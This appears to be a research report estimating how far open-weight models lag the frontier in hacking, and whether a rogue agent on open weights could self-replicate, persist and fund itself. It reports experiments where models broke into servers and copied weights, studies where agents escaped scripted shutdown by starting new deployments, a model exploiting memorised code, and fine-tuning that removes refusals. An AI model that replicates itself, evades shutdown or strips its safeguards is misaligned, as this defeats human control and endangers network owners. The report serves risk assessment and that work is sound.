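AISI did no special elicitation, so it thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do. In the ceiling formula, this means it measured the lag with m, the gain from modification, close to zero.

The ranges also lack active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms, so all models get further than they would on a well-defended network. This distorts the measured lag less than it distorts the scores, because open and closed models face the same undefended network. The lag would be wrong only if one group were better at avoiding detection, which these tests cannot measure.

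The limit of 2.5 million tokens might hold back the newest closed models and so shorten the measured lag. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an analysis of closed models, calls that limit relatively low and finds that recent models gain the most from a larger one. To check this, AISI compared the models again with 50 million tokens per task and its full suite of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

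AISI's internal tests showed a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months looks like real progress. Most of that progress probably came after the end of 2025. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. But the newer range is based on only two models, and the closed models they matched all date from February 2026 or before. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

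### Kimi K3, strong in general and weaker at hacking

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, first as a hosted model. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

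The institutes also ran ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit it can from it. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

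The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months, but AISI's earlier tests allow a rough lower bound. GPT-5.5, from April, had completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. If GPT-5.5 really is better on this range, Kimi K3 trailed by at least three months, but a difference of two successes could easily be luck.

That same month, Kimi K3 was within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' general index. The Decoder conjectures that distillation explains the contrast. US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and programming but see few examples of exploitation. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, so the pattern doesn't hold for all open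 models.

The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Customers get the versions with safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked none of the work, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's check. The measured lag is therefore between a weight-holding agent and a developer or trusted partner who can use a frontier model without those safeguards. An API-dependent agent that rents the public version may have a much smaller hacking advantage over a weight-holding agent than the lag suggests.

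### GLM-5.3 and the index of October 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The delay adds two weeks to the lag for an agent that needs the weights.

On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its Cyber ECI, matching the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) describes this index as a version of ECI computed from about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. An agent could therefore score well on it and still be poor at finding its way through an unfamiliar network.

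Epoch AI put open models' average lag in general ability at four months for the first half of 2026. This figure and the one for hacking cover different models and dates, but they suggest that open models now trail somewhat further in hacking than in general ability.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on its 13 long scenarios. The model completed 3 of them at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Kimi K3 had already improved on GLM-5.2 in these scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long tasks than earlier open models, although it produced no verified solution on the company's hardest suite. Among closed models, Irregular saw the progression that GLM-5.3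 later followed begin with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Without GPT-5.2's score, that interval only hints at the lag.

In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It could compare the altered program with the original, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the effect inflates scores for both open and closed models and may not change the lag much. However, an agent facing unfamiliar software could do worse than its score implies.

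### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

No independent test appears to have shown this yet. Of the open models CAISI and AISI have tested, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, while a later version of Mythos Preview did so six times.

The closest match comes from Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved.

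Anthropic is not a neutral tester, since it competes with Z.ai and was arguing that releasing GLM-5.3's weights was dangerous. But it gains nothing commercially by showing that a free model equals its own. The result is worth taking seriously, but it covers one type of exploit in one program and doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 can sustain a long attack as well as Mythos Preview can.

Epoch AI's index doesn't settle whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview. Counting back 6 to 7 months from the index's publication in October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Counting back the same amount from the release of the weights in late August gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview. Because Mythos Preview was such a large jump, a few weeks can determine whether a model has matched it or only its predecessors.

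Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article, describes a test that the evaluation company Vals published in November. The models had to break into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved customers, met about 81% of the objectives, while an older DeepSeek model with public weights met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the agent had to pass from one company's network into another's, they met 27 and 21 of the 31 objectives respectively. The gap was wider on this longer task, as it was in AISI's tests. The overall gap of about eight percentage points is narrow, but we can't convert it to months without knowing which older closed models also score 73%.

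Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months is the best current estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in peak hacking ability. Someone who needs a cautious upper limit on a rogue agent's ability should assume that GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### From months to length of task

A lag in months doesn't tell anyone what an agent can do. Time horizons make it easier to picture. Suppose the closed frontier's horizon doubles every d months. The best open model has the horizon that closed models had L months ago, and since then theirs has doubled L/d times. Therefore

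closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(L/d)

If the lag equals one doubling time, closed models can complete tasks twice as long as open models can.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this to METR's measurements. It fits trends to the data, finds a lag of about 4.4 months, and derives a ratio of 1.74 from that lag. It calls the computation a simplified reproduction. The ratio follows from a doubling time of 5.5 months, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. But Mozilla gives separate doubling times for open and closed models, and using the other one, 3.9 months, raises the ratio to about 2.2.

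The rest of this calculation assumes a doubling time of 3.9 months for closed models and 5.5 for open ones, although Mozilla's label, "3.9 vs 5.5 mo doubling time, open vs closed", gives them the other way round. The label's order is probably reversed, because AISI's estimates for the closed frontier are much closer to 3.9 months than to 5.5. Using METR's data for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, AISI got 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included.

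When open and closed models improve at different speeds, the right doubling time depends on the question. The ratio of closed to open models' task lengths today equals the closed models' growth over the backward-looking lag, so the closed doubling time applies. With a lag of 4.4 months, the ratio is 2.2.

How soon open models will manage the tasks that closed models manage today depends on the open models' own doubling time, which is 5.5 months. A ratio of 2.2 is 1.13 doublings, so the wait is 6.2 months if the trend holds.

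Mozilla's own ratio is correct if its 4.4 months is the time open models need to reach closed models' current level. Its heading, "Open gets there four months later", can be read that way. On that reading, open models are where closed ones were only 3.1 months ago, and closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. For a safe upper limit on a rogue agent's abilities, 1.74 is the better choice because it assumes the agent can complete longer tasks.

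The table shows how many times longer the closed models' tasks are for several lags and doubling times. The 4.7 months in the middle column is AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

| Backward-looking lag | Closed horizon doubles every 3.9 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 months | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
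| 6.5 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

At AISI's doubling rate, Epoch AI's estimated hacking lag of about 6.5 months means that closed models can complete hacking tasks 2.6 times as long as open models can. The true ratio may be larger, because this calculation assumes steady doubling, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend. Ho's article puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend on the Cyber ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An open model that matches the frontier from just before April is only slightly further behind in months than one that matches Mythos Preview, but it is much less capable.

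AISI can no longer measure the size of that jump with its narrow tasks. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But as recently as November 2025, AISI had estimated 8 months.

### Measured and inferred horizons

Mozilla puts METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If an open model's horizon were 1.74 times shorter, it could complete tasks of about 6.9 hours half the time. With a ratio of 2.2, that would fall to 5.5 hours. These open-model estimates are inferred from a trend, not measured on any particular model. METR has tested some open-weight models, but it doesn't seem to have published a horizon for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

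CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 should not be credited with the full 12 hours, even though it matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, and GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also fell short of Opus 4.6 on long attacks.

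Horizons are shorter for hacking than for software in general. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to seven sets of hacking tasks, gives GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over three hours. It puts the open-weight GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That is also the doubling time for models released since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon should be half the frontier's, or about an hour and a half.

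The number of tokens an agent may use can matter more than the gap between open and closed models, which was a factor of two. When the researchers repeated the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, allowing 10 million tokens, its horizon more than tripled, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Part of the gain must come from the second attempt, since they repeated only the failures. Still, an agent that runs a slightly older model on its own hardware, with no limit on tokens, may complete longer tasks than a better model with a tight limit.

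## Comparing open models with what replication requires

Whether a rogue agent running on its own weights can replicate depends first on how hard replication is, which the lag between open and closed models doesn't measure. Suppose replication requires an ability of at least R on some scale. While the best open model scores below R, no such agent can replicate, even if open models trail by only a few weeks. Once an open model reaches R, the limit on open models' ability no longer prevents replication, however far ahead the frontier is. If closed models reach R at date T, open models follow at about T + L, where L is the forward-looking lag, so a six-month lag delays the threat by about six months.

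This reasoning treats R as an absolute threshold, which stays fixed as AI improves. Copying a file and starting a program have absolute thresholds because they don't get harder as the frontier advances. The threshold is relative for tasks such as hiding from a security team, because the agent needs more skill when the team gets better tools. For these tasks, the agent's skill compared with its opponents' matters more than its skill alone.

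AI companies once had official thresholds for replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Anyone who wants to know whether open models have passed R therefore has to work it out from experiments.

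### Five abilities and one benchmark

An AI agent needs five abilities to replicate: getting computing power, getting money, copying its model to another machine and starting it there, keeping it running while people try to remove it, and adapting when a method stops working.

RepliBench, AISI's set of replication tests, has 20 task families in four domains: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, deploying the model on new hardware, and persisting there. It has no separate domain for adapting. An agent that runs on open weights doesn't need to get weights out of a developer's systems.

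AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models' success rates on 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

RepliBench measures what models can do when testers set them a task, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In reality, an agent would have to do tasks like these in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI therefore thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

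AISI's chart covers both open and closed models, but the report's text gives no separate rate for the open ones. If open models trail by 3 to 10 months, the best of them in December 2026 are roughly comparable to closed models from between February and September 2026. AISI only tested models released up to October 2025, so today's open models would probably exceed 60% on the 11 tasks, and AISI's judgement about real-world conditions doesn't cover them.

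### Copying the model to another machine

Open models could copy themselves in a laboratory well before 2026. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two of them to replicate and gave them the access they needed. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, working copy in 50% of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. A follow-up found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. These results seem to conflict with AISI's finding that models struggle at this stage, most likely because RepliBench sets harder tasks than copying files to a machine the agent can already use.

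In the experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, the agent first had to break into the other machine. The table gives the results for all ten models, excluding runs in which the model refused. The closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of themselves.

| Model | Weights | Working copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 runs | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 | 19% |
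| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0% |

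The first closed model to do at least as well as Qwen3.6-27B was Opus 4.6, which came out three months before the paper, so the open model trailed by at most three months on this task. But the samples are small. The 95% interval is 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, so the two may not be equally good. The set-up also helped the open models somewhat by giving the break-in to one agent and the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory. On the other hand, the Qwen models were far from the largest open models of that spring, and the researchers didn't optimise the harness or the prompts for them.

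Breaking into the target was often easier than getting a copy to work. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run but seldom got a copy working. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control in 64% of its runs and produced a working copy in 19%. This fits AISI's finding that the later stages are harder. But when a run failed after the second agent had started, it was usually because the agent had filled its working memory or a transfer had timed out. Better software around the model could prevent many of those failures.

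Refusals were common. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target and 327 of 421 against the third. These refusals are weak evidence of what a rogue agent would do, since anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

Anthropic ran a later experiment with a stronger open model and weaker machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from end to end in simplified tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the network had eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, each deliberately left with a way in. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

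GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device. The experiment shows an open model directing a spreading process but not reproducing itself, because the Llama copies could hardly have taken over directing the process. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction.

In Anthropic's tests, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Qwen3.6-27B, a model in that size range, completed the whole sequence in tests by Air and colleagues. This may be because their prompt gave the order of the main stages and the target was an ordinary server with a suitable GPU. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on their tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the historical rate.

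### How simple the targets were

Air and colleagues' targets were undefended web applications. Each had one easily exploited flaw and stored the login details for its underlying server where an intruder could find them. Real applications rarely leave login details exposed like this, so an attacker who gets into one usually needs several more steps to control the server.

The prompt also named the target. A rogue agent would have to search the internet for a server it can reach and break into, with enough GPU memory and disk space for its model. The paper describes this search as the likely main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but doesn't test it. Only a small fraction of internet servers have suitable GPUs.

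The same researchers published a simulator that estimates how fast models would replicate without these obstacles. It combines the measured success rates and copying times with an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The researchers call this an upper limit. It may be too high even with unlimited easy targets, because the copies that Opus installed in the experiment were Qwen models, which succeed much less often than Opus. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for small models on household devices.

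Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He doubts that the agents would do as well in a company network with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He argues that an agent would be very conspicuous if it sent 100 gigabytes across such a network for every machine it took over. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes.

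The objection is convincing for an office network but weaker for GPU servers, the machines most useful to the agent, because people who run AI models on them download files of that size all the time. Each replication in the experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. That median comes from ordinary intrusions, though, and the owner of an expensive GPU may notice within hours that someone else is using it.

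### Passing every step in a row

An agent can score well on separate steps and still have a low chance of completing them all. If it succeeds at each of the five abilities 60% of the time, and its successes are independent, it completes all five in about 8% of its attempts (0.6⁵).

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently. The agent could complete the chain in up to 60% of attempts if some situations are easy at every step and the rest are hard throughout, but it might never complete the chain if its failures at different steps fall in different attempts. Scores on separate tests, such as RepliBench's, are not enough to determine where in this range the agent falls.

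Experiments that run the whole sequence avoid this problem, because they measure each step only in the runs that reached it. Opus 4.5 gained control of the target in every run and copied the weights in 86% of them. It started the server software in 81% of the runs where it had copied the weights, and got an answer from the new copy in 23% of the runs where the server software had started. The four rates average 73%, but their product, the share of runs that completed every step, is only 16%, mainly because the last step usually failed.

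Retrying raises an agent's chance of success. With three tries at each step, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets past any one step 94% of the time and past all five 72% of the time. Some benchmark scores already include retries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would score 50%. Retries don't help if the model lacks the skill, and outside the laboratory a failed attempt can alert the machine's owner.

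A population of agents can keep growing only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability p, it produces n × p copies on average, so n × p must exceed 1. This threshold is absolute as long as nobody responds to the spread, but when people do respond, n and p both fall.

At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, a copy would need just over three attempts on average to produce another copy, which takes a few hours against the laboratory's targets. Nobody has measured what share of the servers an agent would try outside the laboratory are as easy as those targets. If it were, say, one in a hundred, and the agent failed on all the others, a copy would need about 300 attempts. At 30 to 60 minutes each, it would have to survive for 6 to 13 days, about as long as companies typically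 need to detect an intruder. The population would probably grow if the share were one in ten, and would probably die out if it were one in a thousand.

### Persisting and adapting

Two studies from the Shanghai AI Laboratory examine what agents do when something threatens to shut them down. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested each of 21 open and closed models ten times in each of two settings, without telling the models to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of programs across many machines, and had permission to issue commands to the cluster.

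In one setting, the agent had to restore an overloaded service. Starting more copies is the normal remedy, so the researchers measured how often an agent started more than it needed, rather than whether it replicated at all. Qwen2.5-72B did so in every trial and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. Over half of the models noticeably overused copies in at least some conditions.

The other setting comes closer to persistence. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Starting more copies inside the same deployment, the group of copies that Kubernetes manages together, was useless because the process would remove those too. The agent had to set up a new, separate deployment. Most models started extra copies, but few escaped in this way:

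| Model | Weights | Started a copy | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 90% | 20% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 90% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Open | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 80% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 0% | 0% |

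Apart from DeepSeek-V3, the open models almost never escaped the shutdown. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and even the weakest open models in Air and colleagues' experiments are newer, so the low rates are weak evidence of what an agent could do today. The test was also easy in that the agent already had the commands and hardware it needed, and the process shutting it down never searched for the new deployment. A human administrator would have found it in the cluster's list of deployments.

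The researchers also forbade the agent to use cluster resources in the overload setting, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. When they also told the agent that it would be replaced if it failed, the rate rose to 30%. They interpreted this as the threat to its survival weakening the model's restraint, but with ten trials, the rise is a single run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating under the ban, while Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial.

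The laboratory's broader risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assesses newer models, seven of them open, including GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2, and six closed. It adds a replication scenario in which the agent faces persistent threats of termination, much like Zhang and colleagues' second setting. The scenario is limited as a test of survival in the same way, because the threat is scripted and doesn't change when the agent finds a way around it.

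Their hacking tests are better evidence of how well models adapt. Models solved easy and medium puzzles quickly, usually on the first try. When an approach failed, they seldom found the error or tried a different approach, and they consistently failed at puzzles that needed long planning. These tests ended in January 2026. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have since got much further into long attacks, so part of this weakness has gone.

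Open models can also adapt to unfamiliar machines to some extent. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments found a different kind of flaw on each server and chose their own ways to transfer the weights. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. But a machine stays the same while the agent works out how to use it, and none of these experiments included a defender who studied the agent's methods and changed the defences in response.

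### Earning money under pursuit

METR argued in its threat model that even fairly weak agents could earn money, and the costs make it plausible that they could support themselves. Qwen3.6-27B can run on one A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent would have to earn about $720 to $1,440 every 30 days to keep one copy running. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s, which rent for $3,600 to $5,760 over the same period. Many people of ordinary skill earn that much online, honestly or by fraud, and an agent can work around the clock. To add more copies, an agent would have to earn more than it spends, but it wouldn't have to be near the frontier.

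The opposing view is that earning money is easy compared with keeping both the money and the machines while people try to take them away. Growth makes this harder because more copies leave more traces. The copies all run the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and investigators who learn to recognise one copy can look for the rest.

These two views can be reconciled because they apply to populations of different sizes. METR's view is persuasive for a few agents that nobody is looking for. A population large enough to do serious harm would attract organised opposition, and then its income would matter less than how fast it replaces the copies it loses. Investigators could also trace agents that pay for their servers by following the payments, which agents on stolen hardware don't make.

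In 2024, open models could already copy a model and start it on machines they had access to, and by May 2026 they could also break into a badly secured server first. An agent running on an open model could therefore obtain computing power from poorly protected machines once it had found them, but whether it could find enough of them is untested. The evidence on obtaining money is weaker because it comes from simplified tasks, but nothing suggests that this takes far more skill than open models have. Renting servers under a false identity may still be an obstacle, as it was for the models available in early 2026.

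The requirement that today's models probably can't meet is surviving for weeks against people who are actively hunting the agent, and adapting as they change their methods. No public experiment has shown any model doing this, open or closed, but none has set the task, so this is weaker evidence than a failed test would be. Meeting this requirement also depends more than the others on the defenders, so an open model could improve a great deal and still fall short, or suddenly succeed where the defenders are poorly equipped.

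## How much a downloaded model can be improved

Most published scores for open-weight models measure them roughly as their developers released them. AISI, for instance, did no special elicitation in its hacking tests. But anyone who has the weights can build a better harness, give the model more computation per task, fine-tune it on one skill, or distil a closed model into it. The term m in the ceiling formula is the ability gained in these ways.

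Only improvements to the released version count toward m. Open-weight developers fine-tune their models at length, and some have been accused of distilling closed ones. The measured lag already reflects any gains from this, so adding them to m would count them twice.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI researchers tried to make their own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could around the time of its release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more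 likely.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. Removing refusals can matter more than any added skill. In Air and colleagues' experiments, counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate from 19% to 7%. The comparisons in the previous section already leave refusals out, so training the model not to refuse doesn't shorten the lag any further.

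For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal data. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Hacking matters more for replication, but the training improved it much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed anything without hints.

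One reason is that the released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced helpful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in these areas, so a few hundred more puzzles made little difference.

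### Why the study helps to bound m, and where it falls short

A fine-tuning experiment proves only that m is at least as large as the gain it achieved. OpenAI's experiment is still evidence about the upper limit, because OpenAI had better training methods than almost any outsider and a larger budget than a rogue agent is likely to have. If its researchers found almost no gain in hacking, an agent with a few stolen GPUs would probably find none either. Testers could repeat the procedure for every important open-weight model by measuring it as released, having a strong team improve it, and comparing both versions with older closed models.

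OpenAI released o3 about three and a half months before gpt-oss. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored below o3 in hacking, so it was at least that far behind.

The result may not carry over to other models. gpt-oss had already received much of the training that could have improved it, and a model with less of that training would have more to gain. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models in their comparison, and they note that they therefore underestimate those models' worst case. They also used a simple harness and a small set of puzzles that included no unknown flaws in real software. A small improvement would not show up in a score of 0% on the simulated networks, and any improvement may look different in a newer model that starts above zero. The weights also remain public, so people can apply methods invented years later, and m can grow over time for any given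 model.

### A specialised team can recover months on a narrow skill

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, achieved a much larger gain. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it turned Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, into a programming specialist. Cursor first continued the model's basic training on a large body of text, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, inside the same harness its customers use.

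The table gives scores in percent on Cursor's private benchmark and two public ones.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2, made from Kimi K2.5 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48.4 | 52.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 56.5 | 60.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 59.1 | 64.8 | 74.8 |
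| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

These gains can be expressed in months using the closed models' release dates. On CursorBench, Opus 4.5 beat Kimi K2.5, but the first closed model to beat Composer 2 was GPT-5.4, released more than three months after Opus 4.5. Cursor's training therefore recovered at least three months of lag. The true figure could be higher, because Cursor did not list closed models older than Opus 4.5, and some of those may also have beaten Kimi.

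The other two benchmarks show a smaller gain or none. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the same method gives a gain of at least two months. But OpenAI reports 62.2% for GPT-5.2 in its own harness, and using that score lowers the minimum to a few weeks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, Opus 4.5 beats both Kimi and Composer 2, so the benchmark shows no gain.

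The gain was largest on CursorBench, the test that most resembled the training, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. All the Composer scores also come from Cursor itself. The work required GPUs in three regions and clusters that could each run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. It shows what a well-funded team can do with a downloaded model, but a rogue agent is unlikely to do the same by itself. If such a team published its weights, though, an agent could download the improved model.

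Small models have more room to improve. In *Pen-Strategist* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles from 72.4% to 85.7%, still 2 points below GPT-4o, which was two years old. In another test, the trained model succeeded 17 times, compared with 5 for the original, and slightly outperformed GPT-5. Such gains barely raise the ceiling, which depends on the best open model, but they help an agent whose hardware can only run a small model. In the formula, m then offsets part of h.

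### Better harnesses

A harness can improve a model's results without changing its weights, by dividing the work, keeping records or supplying tools. Human teams build the best harnesses, but an agent can download a published one as easily as it downloads a model, and installing it takes little computing power.

A harness closed the whole gap on one benchmark, which tests how well agents train AI models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to prepare a small base model for a particular test. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agent had to find data, write the training code and decide what to try. Its score is an average over four base models and seven tests.

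*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in Claude Code, a general programming harness, and 39.0 in the TrainExplorer harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, scored 36.2 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The TrainExplorer harness uses separate agents to propose, run and analyse experiments. It gives them a library drawn from more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time so that they can tell which changes helped.

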